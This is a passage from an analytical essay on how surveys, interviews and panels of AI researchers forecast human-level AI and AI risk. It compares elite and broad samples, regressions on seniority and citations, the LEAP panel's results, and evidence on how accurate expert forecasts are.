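Walsh invited people through an e-mail list instead of polling them in person, and honours played only a small part in whom he chose. His 200 AI experts had published at AAAI's 2015 conference or at the 2011 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Both conferences are selective, but a first-year doctoral student could publish at either. The 2011 conference also predates most of deep learning's successes.

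For robotics, Walsh sent questionnaires to researchers with papers at a leading 2016 conference and to Fellows of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) who belonged to its robotics society. An IEEE fellowship is an honour much like AAAI's. He continued until at least 100 people had replied, and received 101 responses. He does not report how many respondents were Fellows or give their answers separately, so the survey cannot show whether Fellows' views differed from those of other roboticists.

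Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine that can do most jobs as well as an ordinary person. The roboticists' median dates for a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI were 2033, 2065 and 2118, and the AI authors' were 2035, 2061 and 2109.

The 90 percent dates, 2109 and 2118, are less precise than they look. Respondents chose from a list of years that ended at 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". Walsh calculated medians by interpolating between the two nearest dates, but the list has no date after 2100, so both figures must depend on whatever end point he assigned to "after 2100". The answers show only that more than half of each group chose "after 2100" or "never" for the 90 percent question.

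The order of Walsh's questions may also have led respondents to give later dates, as it may have done for full automation in the broad surveys. Before giving a date for HLMI, they had to judge whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. Müller and Bostrom's respondents did not do this, so it may account for part of the 11 years between TOP100's even-chance date and that of Walsh's AI authors. It does not explain well why Walsh's experts gave later dates than the readers of a news website, who judged the same 70 occupations.

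### Ford's interviews

Martin Ford, a writer on automation, interviewed 23 people he had chosen himself for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, as well as Bostrom, Russell and Etzioni, the main figures in the 2016 quarrel. A few, such as Bostrom, were well known for their writing or their companies rather than for technical research.

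Ford asked each of them for a year by which there would be at least a 50 percent chance of human-level AI. Eighteen gave a year, but only two let him print their names with their answers. The earliest answer was Ray Kurzweil's, 2029, and the latest was Rodney Brooks's, 2200. The average was 2099 and the median was about 2093.

That median is more than 40 years later than TOP100's, even though Ford asked his question five years after Müller and Bostrom did, when deep learning had already had major successes. With so few people, Ford's choice of a single interviewee could change the result. Without Brooks, the average would have been about six years earlier.

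An interviewer can ask what someone means by "human-level" and why they expect it to take so long. Pew Research Center interviewed AI experts alongside a survey for this reason, and it describes the interviews as more detailed than the survey but not representative of experts in general. Public debates can likewise show where the participants disagree, but not how many of their colleagues take each side. In August 2025, four researchers, including Bengio, debated how far away AGI was at a conference session announced in IJCAI's *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025). The session also covered definitions, milestones and what evidence would count.

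### Two AAAI panels

AAAI has twice asked a committee of senior researchers to think about the future of AI. Eric Horvitz, then AAAI's president, set up the first, a panel on long-term AI futures, in 2008 and led it with Bart Selman. The members, who included Etzioni and David McAllester, met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975.

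Unlike Etzioni's poll, the panel covered danger directly. In the interim report of August 2009, Horvitz and Selman wrote that the members were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, and about a large-scale loss of control over AI. The members still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

The report gave no dates and no count of opinions, so "sceptical overall" could describe a panel with one dissenter or eight. Readers could not tell from it that one member, McAllester, either already thought self-improving machines were inevitable or would later come to think so.

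AAAI's second panel, on the future of AI research, partly solved this problem by adding a survey. Under another president, Francesca Rossi, about two dozen senior researchers wrote chapters on 17 topics. The panel also surveyed a wider group, and 475 people responded. According to the report, published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

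The question behind that figure was about method, not timing, so someone who expected a new method to produce AGI within five years could have given the same answer. The percentages describe all 475 respondents, who were not an elite sample, rather than the senior researchers who wrote the chapters.

Stanford University's AI100 project calls together a new study panel every five years to write a report. The reports can show how informed opinion changes, but because each panel has new members, a change of tone between two reports may reflect the choice of panelists as much as the progress of AI.

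### How LEAP chooses its computer scientists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, avoids this difficulty by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has asked its members five or six questions roughly once a month since June 2025. The members come from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

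Murphy and colleagues found most of their computer scientists in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. They searched for papers on AI and computer vision published since 2012 with at least 30 citations, and invited the 200 authors whose papers had the most citations. Starting in 2012 removes much of the advantage that TOP100's all-years ranking gave to older work.

A ranking by total citations still favours people who have written many papers, so Murphy and colleagues made a separate list of authors who first published within about the past 12 years. They divided each paper's citations by its age, added up the results for each author, and took the top 100. They also invited the lead authors whose papers reviewers rated most highly at two major machine-learning conferences. When they needed more answers, they extended the citation lists and added professors from ten highly ranked computer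 science departments.

The lists of computer scientists eventually included 719 people, 61 of whom (about 8 percent) completed at least one survey. The published total is 76 because the institute also recruited through referrals and a magazine's list of influential people in AI, and because it sorts members by their current job. Someone invited for their highly cited papers counts as an industry expert if they now work at an AI company.

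Of the 76 people in LEAP's computer science group, 41 are professors, 30 of them at leading institutions, and others are doctoral students. Only ten are among the 200 most cited authors in AI, though the industry group may include more of the 200. These ten are the members most like Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group, and there are about a third as many of them as the 29 people who answered that survey.

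Murphy and colleagues collected the same facts about everyone they first invited, so they know more than earlier organisers did about the people who did not join. Twenty-eight percent of those who answered the first survey had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Employees of the top AI labs were 8 percent of respondents but 18 percent of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to members of under-represented groups to correct for this, the main results barely changed.

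This weighting is an improvement on the polls of Fellows and TOP100, but it corrects only for characteristics that the researchers recorded. If sceptical professors are more likely to refuse to take part than enthusiastic professors of the same age, experience and continent, the weighted results will still overstate professors' enthusiasm.

### Do the computer scientists stand apart?

In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the four fields were small and rarely statistically significant. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of fields, 32 (7.8 percent) were significant, while chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Economists were not consistently more doubtful about AI than computer scientists, and people in the industry were not consistently more excited.

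However, the groups are too small to reliably show moderate differences between them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers. On one LEAP question, the experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist 18 percent of US working hours in 2030. The published figures imply that individual forecasts had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 60 people in each field, a comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least seven or eight points, over a third of the median.

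The published comparisons are also between fields and don't separate eminent researchers from others. A computer scientist with 100,000 citations is in the same group as a promising doctoral student. The usual headline figure for "experts" weights the four fields equally, so three-quarters of it comes from people outside the computer science group.

Experts and superforecasters also mostly agree. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that when the two groups differed in the fourth wave, in late 2025, experts tended to predict more progress. By the following spring, superforecasters predicted earlier dates than experts on two prominent questions. They expected an AI model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030, and they gave a slightly earlier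 date for AGI.

### The AGI forecast of spring 2026

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The question had two parts:

1. What is the probability that, before 2100, more than 50 percent of LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists?
2. If that happens, in what year will it happen?

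The article defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. It is unclear which definition the panellists had in mind.

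The median expert gave an 80 percent probability that a majority would agree before 2100. The median expert also estimated that, if a majority did agree by then, there was a 25 percent chance it would happen by 2039, a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80 percent, and their median year was 2047.

The date of 2050 is easy to misquote as an even chance of AGI by 2050. It applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Multiplying the two gives a 40 percent chance by 2050, and the same calculation gives 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065. On a straight line between the last two dates, the overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2057. (This is approximate, since the median answers to the two parts may come from different people.)

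The question is also about the panel's opinion and only indirectly about a machine. A company might release a system that meets the definition in 2040, and the panel might argue about it until 2045. The panel might also declare AGI too soon because a product impressed its members. LEAP's organisers have promised at least three years of surveys, so anyone forecasting agreement in 2050 also has to guess who will be on the panel by then.

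No public record will show the day on which AGI arrives, so asking about a vote at least gives the question an answer that anyone can check. But such questions are easy to misreport. In its first wave, LEAP described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each was closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the first version of the institute's report presented as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. However, someone who was sure that a quarter of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and sure that they would be wrong, would have answered 25 percent. The institute corrected its wording after readers objected. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability of a majority.

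Sources differ slightly on how many people responded to the eighth wave. AIMultiple, a technology research firm, reports 257 respondents, made up of 205 experts and 52 superforecasters. The institute writes that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and eighth waves. The two may have counted incomplete surveys differently.

The forecasts also predate September 2026, when OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The median LEAP expert had given a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040.

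### Later waves

The reports on the next two waves give no new date for AGI, but the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, bears on the quarrel between Etzioni and his critics. Etzioni had inferred a lack of danger from a late date. LEAP asked about danger separately for a world of slow progress and a world of rapid progress. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

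| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts therefore agreed with Etzioni that slower progress means less danger, but they still saw some danger. A 2 percent chance of at least several hundred million deaths would be a serious risk for any other technology. The scenarios differ only in progress up to 2030, so very capable AI could still arrive later in the century in the slow scenario, which may be why the risk in that scenario rises after 2030.

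The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July, asked about the benefits of AI. The median expert forecast that US life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Experts expected average life satisfaction to stay almost unchanged in either case.

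### What each design gains and loses

| Design | Examples | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off vote | Dartmouth 2006, Walsh 2017 | Counts many opinions at little cost | Gives no reasons and no second chance if the wording is ambiguous |
| Conversation | Ford 2018, IJCAI 2025 | Brings out reasons and clears up misunderstandings | Covers a few people whom the organiser picked |
| Committee | Asilomar 2009, AI100 | Gives members time to study a subject and agree on proposals | Hides how many members disagreed, and by how much |
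| Repeated panel | LEAP | Tracks the same people and scores their forecasts | Asks so much that most of those invited stay away |

Polling the same people repeatedly shows how individuals change their minds, while separate polls show only a change in the overall results, which may come from a change in who answered. In the first and eighth waves of LEAP, participants rated how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Most participants' ratings stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15 percent rose by more than a point and 11 percent fell by more than a point.

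That advantage comes with a low response rate. LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year, but its surveys take a median of 44 minutes each, and only about 8 percent of the listed computer scientists have completed one. The number of experts taking part fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves. Etzioni's question took the Fellows perhaps a minute, and 41 percent of them replied. The most famous researchers are presumably also among the busiest, so an organiser who wants to hear from them may learn more from one good question than from a monthly questionnaire.

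Panellists may also become less typical of their field over time. LEAP shows them how others answered and will show them how accurate they were, which should improve their forecasts. But after two years they will have had far more practice at forecasting than the colleagues they are supposed to represent.

Anonymity also affects the answers. Sixteen of the 18 people who gave Ford a date did not want their names beside it, which suggests that eminent researchers are wary of committing themselves publicly. Members of a committee or a public debate are not anonymous, so these formats may make opinion look more moderate than it is.

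An organiser can follow open-ended questions or discussion with a vote. In its first wave, LEAP asked members to describe the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. Their answers included made-up facts, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the second wave, the institute listed the most common answers and asked what share of the panel would still consider each one serious at the end of 2030. The Asilomar panel could similarly have taken a few minutes to vote anonymously on its conclusions before its members went home, and we would now know how many of them disagreed.

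## Do senior and highly cited researchers answer differently?

In a broad survey, everyone gets the same questions, and the organisers can look up each respondent's years in the field and citation count. They can then test whether eminence affects opinions by checking whether forecasts change with experience or citations.

### The regression on the 2016 answers

In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They found that neither citations nor seniority predicted when a researcher expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined strictly as machines that outdo human workers at every task.

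Their method was a regression, which estimates how an answer varies with several features at once and so separates the effect of each from the others. In simplified form, the equation was:

log(wait) = a + b × citations + c × seniority + (region, gender and question format)

The wait is the number of years within which a respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. Seniority is the number of years since the respondent started a PhD. Citations are on a logarithmic scale, so going from 100 to 1,000 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Grace and colleagues measured seniority and citations in standard deviations from the average. Judging from their comparison of respondents with non-respondents, one standard deviation was about nine years of seniority, or about eight times as many citations.

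The equation predicts the logarithm of the wait, so a coefficient of c multiplies the wait by e^c. The coefficient for citations was −0.103, and e^−0.103 is 0.90. A researcher one standard deviation above the average in citations expected a wait about 10 percent shorter than an otherwise similar researcher with average citations. The standard error, which measures how far chance might have moved the coefficient, was 0.133. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the coefficient runs from −0.363 to 0.157, so the true multiplier probably lies between 0.70 and 1.17.

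The table shows the same calculation for the other features. The last column shows how a 40-year wait, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format, would change.

| Difference between two researchers | Best estimate of the multiplier | 95% interval | A 40-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more citations | 0.90 | 0.70–1.17 | 28–47 years |
| One standard deviation more seniority | 1.10 | 0.85–1.42 | 34–57 years |
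| First degree from Europe instead of Asia | 1.7 | 1.1–2.6 | 44–102 years |
| First degree from North America instead of Asia | 2.9 | 1.9–4.3 | 76–172 years |

The first two intervals include 1, the value that indicates no effect. If citations and seniority made no difference, chance alone would produce estimates at least this far from 1 nearly half the time.

The best estimates also point in opposite directions, as researchers with more citations tend to expect a shorter wait and more senior researchers a longer one. Eminent researchers are usually both highly cited and senior. For someone two standard deviations above average in citations and three in seniority, the two effects almost cancel out, and an expected wait of 40 years becomes about 43.

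### Where researchers took their first degree

Region made a far bigger difference. Without adjusting for other features, the combined forecast of researchers with a first degree from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

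The two groups disagreed much less about the near future. Both expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in about ten years, and their estimates differed by less than six months. For surgeons, the Asian graduates said 31 years and the North Americans 41. For the automation of every occupation, the Asian graduates said 104 years and the North Americans 169.

Grace and colleagues used where respondents earned their first degree as a proxy for where they came from, and noted that many of those who graduated in Asia now study or work elsewhere. They did not explain the gap. It could come from different attitudes to technology, different habits in answering surveys, or something else the regression left out.

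The gap appeared again in later surveys. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that graduates from Asia expected a wait about 38 percent shorter than those from North America. The paper gives 49 percent, but that figure is again a coefficient on a logarithmic scale, not a percentage. Like their result on question wording, this is weak evidence on its own. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that Asian graduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the other respondents as a group.

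The regional gap is wide enough to distort the dates predicted by a group such as TOP100, in which Americans were strongly represented. In 2016, about 31 percent of respondents had a first degree from Asia, 27 percent from Europe and 25 percent from North America. According to the regression, a sample of only North American graduates would predict waits nearly twice as long as that mixed sample would, even if fame had no effect on opinion. Anyone comparing Fellows or highly cited authors with a broad survey therefore has to compare people from the same region.

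### The 2019 and 2023 surveys

Zhang and colleagues ran similar regressions on 289 forecasts from authors at the same two conferences, using a somewhat less strict definition of HLMI. Neither citations nor years since the first degree, which they used as a stand-in for age, had a significant effect on the forecast date.

Unlike in 2016, researchers with more citations predicted a slightly longer wait, and those with more years since their first degree predicted a slightly shorter one. A real effect of meaningful size should usually have the same direction in two surveys of such similar groups, so the reversal suggests that both sets of estimates are mostly noise.

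Like the 2016 survey, the 2023 survey showed no significant effect of citations or time in the field on when respondents expected HLMI. It had nearly eight times as many respondents, but it is a much weaker test than that suggests, because Grace and colleagues looked up public data on careers and citations for a random sample of only 369 of them, and not all of those had received the question about HLMI. The comparison by citations covers 229 people and the one by time in the field covers 208, whereas the comparison by region covers about 1,600.

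They divided these people into quarters by citation count, with 57 in the top quarter. If forecasts varied about as much as in 2016, the comparison could reliably detect a difference between two quarters only when one expected a wait about twice as long as the other.

The 2023 survey also broke down answers about danger. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants divided 100 percent probability among five possible outcomes of HLMI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table shows how many gave that outcome at least 5 percent.

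| Group | Share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
| All participants | 58% |
| At least 100 citations | 62% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 55% |
| In current field for 10 years or more | 51% |
| In current field for 20 years or more | 48% |

Highly cited researchers answered much like everyone else. The share falls somewhat with time in the field, so veterans may worry a little less. But Grace and colleagues do not report group sizes, and in a group of 50, chance alone could move the share by 14 points either way. They concluded that seniority had little effect.

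These figures also bear on Etzioni's claim that the experts do not see superintelligence as a threat. More than half of the participants with at least 10,000 citations put the chance of an outcome on the scale of human extinction at 5% or higher. But they answered seven years after the Fellows and may have been less worried in 2016.

Answers differed more by how much people had thought about the subject. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median estimate was 9 percent among participants who had thought about the question a lot and 5 percent among those who had thought about it little. Reflection may not be the cause, since worried people have more reason to reflect. The difference does fit Müller and Bostrom's survey, where interest in general AI seemed to matter more than fame.

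Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Generation Lab, a polling company, in which 216 computer science professors said how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Seventy-two percent were optimistic and 17 percent pessimistic. In the broad survey of the same year, 68 percent of participants thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but these results also suggest that professors' views are similar to those of the broader group.

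A newer broad survey might settle some of this. Katja Grace ran another round in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for recent results in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that hers should be out soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, still relied on the 2023 survey for researchers' HLMI date. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. Someone could hold that policy view whether they expected HLMI in five years or 50.

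### Why the surveys can't rule out a difference

The lack of a significant effect doesn't show that there is no effect. The 2016 intervals are wide, partly because citations build up over a career, so highly cited researchers tend to be senior. The regression therefore includes few people who are one but not the other, which makes it hard to separate the effect of citations from that of seniority.

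The intervals also describe a difference of one standard deviation, and Fellows' careers are much further than that above the average. The median career among the 2016 respondents was six years. Fellows elected in the programme's first five years were usually chosen for at least a decade of contributions, so most had been working in AI since about 1984 or earlier. By 2016 most had worked in the field for at least 32 years, or about 35 counting from the start of the PhD, which is roughly three standard deviations above the survey's average of 8.6 years.

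The interval for seniority becomes very wide over three standard deviations. Compared with an average respondent who has the same number of citations, a researcher as senior as an early Fellow could expect a wait anywhere from 38 percent shorter to nearly three times as long. A 40-year wait could become anything from 25 to 115 years. This assumes that each extra year has the same effect, which nobody can check with so few veterans in the data.

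Grace and colleagues write that many highly cited researchers took part in the 2016 survey. Respondents averaged 2,741 citations, but a few people with very many raised that average. If citation counts followed the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, only about ten of the 352 respondents would have had more than 20,000. The survey would then include fewer of the most cited authors in AI than the 29 who answered for TOP100.

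The broad surveys are therefore most informative about researchers of moderate standing. Someone with 15 years of experience and a few thousand citations probably gives much the same dates as a new doctoral student, give or take a third. The best guess is that people like the Fellows do not differ much either, but the data are consistent with a large difference in either direction.

### Who answers broad surveys

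Polls have few eminent respondents partly because few researchers are eminent and partly because senior people reply less often. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up the careers of the people who had replied and of 399 randomly chosen authors who had not.

| | Replied | Did not reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Typical citations (from the average logarithm) | about 365 | about 600 |

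These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, though Grace and colleagues call them small. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that people who replied were more likely to work at universities and had a lower h-index, a measure that combines how many papers a researcher has published with how often others cite them. In 2023, authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average author. Overall, 15 percent of those invited took part, which implies a response rate of about 10 percent for these highly cited authors.

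The obvious reason for senior researchers not to reply is that they are busy, and a $50 payment presumably means less to a professor than to a student. Some people also decline because of their opinions. In her FAQ on the surveys, Katja Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which such people might have made up something like 10 percent of those who did not reply, although she doubts that the true share is so high. It is unknown whether senior researchers are more likely than junior ones to decline for this reason.

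The absence of some senior researchers does not distort the average forecast much. In 2016, including everyone who did not reply would have raised the average time in the field from 8.6 years to about 10.6. By the regression's estimates, that change in seniority would move a forecast of 40 years to somewhere between 39 and 43 years. A critic who attributes early or late dates in the broad surveys to the absence of the field's leaders would have to show that those leaders think very differently from participants with the same seniority and citations.

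But the low response rate is a good reason to seek out eminent researchers. The organisers of a broad survey could add them to the list, pursue their replies more persistently and give them less weight in the overall average, so that the extra replies did not distort it. Elite polls show that higher response rates are possible, since 41 percent of the Fellows answered Etzioni and 29 percent of TOP100 answered Müller and Bostrom, compared with 21, 20 and 15 percent in the broad surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2023.

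### Age and generation

Age could affect the forecasts of an older group such as TOP100 in two ways. People may become more cautious, or more set in their views, as they grow older. What they learned early in their careers may also continue to shape their views, however old they are now, which population researchers call a cohort effect.

A single survey cannot show whether caution comes with age or from having lived through the collapse of expert systems in the late 1980s, because everyone with 30 years of experience in 2016 had started in about 1986. Comparing surveys from different years would help. If caution comes with age, people with 30 years of experience should be equally cautious in 2016 and 2036. If it comes from living through the collapse, it should disappear from the surveys as that generation retires.

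The Fellows and the conference authors belonged to different generations. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. From then until 2016, AAAI elected at most 45 Fellows, so at least 148 of the 193 who received Etzioni's question had been elected earlier. The number of Fellows working on deep learning depends on how one defines such work, but few leaders in deep learning were Fellows yet.

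The typical respondent to the 2016 broad survey, by contrast, had started in about 2010 and had seen little except success. When asked which half of their careers had seen faster progress, 67 percent of respondents chose the second and 10 percent the first. For someone with a six-year career, the second half began in 2013. A Fellow who started in 1980 would have been comparing the years before and after 1998, and the first half included both the boom in expert systems and the AI winter that followed.

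In the broad surveys, which asked older and younger researchers the same questions, any difference between their forecasts was too small to detect. The Fellows and the conference authors answered different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the older generation's experience leads it to expect a longer wait.

### Do older scientists resist new ideas?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, respondents to a poll dominated by older researchers would underestimate new methods such as deep learning.

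Hull, Tessner and Diamond tested whether older scientists are slower to accept new ideas in *Planck's Principle* (1978), using British scientists' reactions to Darwin's theory of evolution in the ten years after its publication in 1859. Older scientists were somewhat more likely to reject the theory, but age explained less than 10 percent of the variation in who accepted it.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found more support for Planck's view. They studied research areas in the life sciences after 452 eminent scientists died while still active. The scientists' collaborators published less in those areas, while outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

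This result is about the influence of eminent scientists on other people. Outsiders may have avoided a field because a famous researcher and their allies dominated it, even if that researcher would have welcomed them. The result doesn't show that famous researchers are slow to change their own minds, which is what matters for a poll. But if leading figures shape which ideas their colleagues pursue, as the result suggests, the answers of 80 Fellows may be less independent of one another than those of 80 scattered conference authors, and so contain less information than their number implies.

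Another theory predicts that older researchers will expect human-level AI sooner than younger ones. It extends computer scientist Pattie Maes's observation that colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into machines tended to expect the technology just in time to save them.

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They compared the dates in published predictions with estimates of how long each forecaster could expect to live. The predictions did not cluster around the end of the forecaster's life. Forecasters commonly predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

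The regressions are consistent with this. More senior researchers did not give clearly earlier dates in the 2016 survey, nor did those with more years since their first degree in the 2019 survey. But a regression measures only the net effect of age. Some older researchers might give late dates because they are too attached to earlier methods, while others give early dates because they hope to see AI before they die. Their average could then look the same as their students'.

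### Eminent researchers who changed their minds

Some of the most eminent AI researchers have shortened their forecasts. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, he told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. Soon afterwards he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate hearing that July that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades.

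These are clear counter-examples to the idea that eminent scientists never change their minds, but they are not a hard test of it. Planck was writing about people who had to accept a rival's theory. Hinton and Bengio only had to give up a forecast, because neural networks, which they had spent their careers on, had worked better than they had hoped.

Someone who had doubted neural networks would be a better test. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had for decades criticised the idea that such methods could lead to real thought, said in a 2023 interview, at 78, that recent systems had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. He found this frightening. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Hinton and Bengio, continued to argue that language models lacked basic abilities and that fears of AI taking over were misplaced.

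Stories like these are a poor guide to how often eminent researchers change their minds, because newspapers have more reason to interview a famous scientist who has reversed his position than one whose views have stayed the same. Following the same people over time avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues matched the 2016 and 2019 answers of 49 conference authors. The date by which the group gave HLMI an even chance moved from 2062 to 2076, despite three years of rapid progress in deep learning. The shift could be due to chance, but there was no sign that these researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner.

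Hinton and Bengio announced their new estimates in the months after the release of ChatGPT, between the broad surveys of 2022 and 2023, which showed a 13-year shift in the forecast date for HLMI. They may have changed their estimates more than most of their colleagues did, but it isn't clear that they did so sooner, and researchers with far shorter careers were revising their forecasts in the same direction.

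Hinton's answer to the 2016 poll of Fellows is not public, but if he already expected a wait of 30 to 50 years, he would have been one of the 54 who chose "In more than 25 years". He later said he no longer holds that view. AAAI would have to ask the surviving Fellows again to find out how many of the others have changed their minds.

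## Do eminent researchers forecast more accurately?

If highly cited researchers give the same dates for human-level AI as their colleagues, their forecasts can't be any more accurate. The broad surveys did not rule out a large difference between the most senior researchers and the rest, but the senior researchers' forecasts could then be either more or less accurate. Testing this requires forecasts whose outcomes are known. Eminent AI researchers have made very few of these, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

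### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. A forecaster gives a probability p that an event will happen, and the score is (p − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

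Scoring forecasts by squared error, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70 percent likely. If they report p, their average score will be 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is lowest when p is 0.7. If their score were instead the probability they gave to whatever happened, with higher scores being better, the average would be 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, and they could maximise it by claiming to be certain. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes*, warn against rules of this kind because they encourage extreme overconfidence.

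A forecaster's average score over many questions reflects both calibration and discrimination. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 30 percent, the event happens about 30 percent of the time. Discrimination means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. *Expert Political Judgment* notes that a cautious forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still discriminate poorly. In a city where it rains one day in five, someone who forecasts a 20 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

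A forecaster's score on a single question is mostly luck. An organiser would need two forecasters to each answer about 350 unrelated yes-or-no questions to reliably tell which one is right 70 percent of the time and which is right 60 percent of the time.

### Experts against laypeople

The best-known study of expert forecasting is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Dan Gardner and Tetlock summarise it in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). Over two decades, some 280 volunteers, who were political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists, made about 28,000 predictions on subjects such as inflation, elections and war in Korea. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same.

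Even so, Collins reports that these experts outperformed laypeople, in this case a group of Berkeley undergraduates, though they barely beat a strategy of giving each of three possible outcomes a 33 percent chance.

The study may also have made experts look worse than they are. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part, and there was no public competition to make them try their hardest. Econlib (2005) defended experts by arguing that Tetlock's questions left out the easy ones. This could hide their advantage over laypeople, just as a chemist would hardly stand out in a quiz with only questions that chemists disagree on.

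Other studies also favour experts over laypeople, but how much depends on the measure. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academics and non-experts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 incentives, some financial and some psychological. The academics' estimates were closer to the results, but the academics were no better than the non-experts at ranking the incentives in the right order.

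In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on the 38 questions resolved so far. That would place them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

All this is a reason to ask AI researchers about AI before asking newspaper readers, but not to prefer an AAAI Fellow to an ordinary conference author, because someone who publishes at a machine-learning conference is already an expert.

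### Eminent experts against ordinary ones

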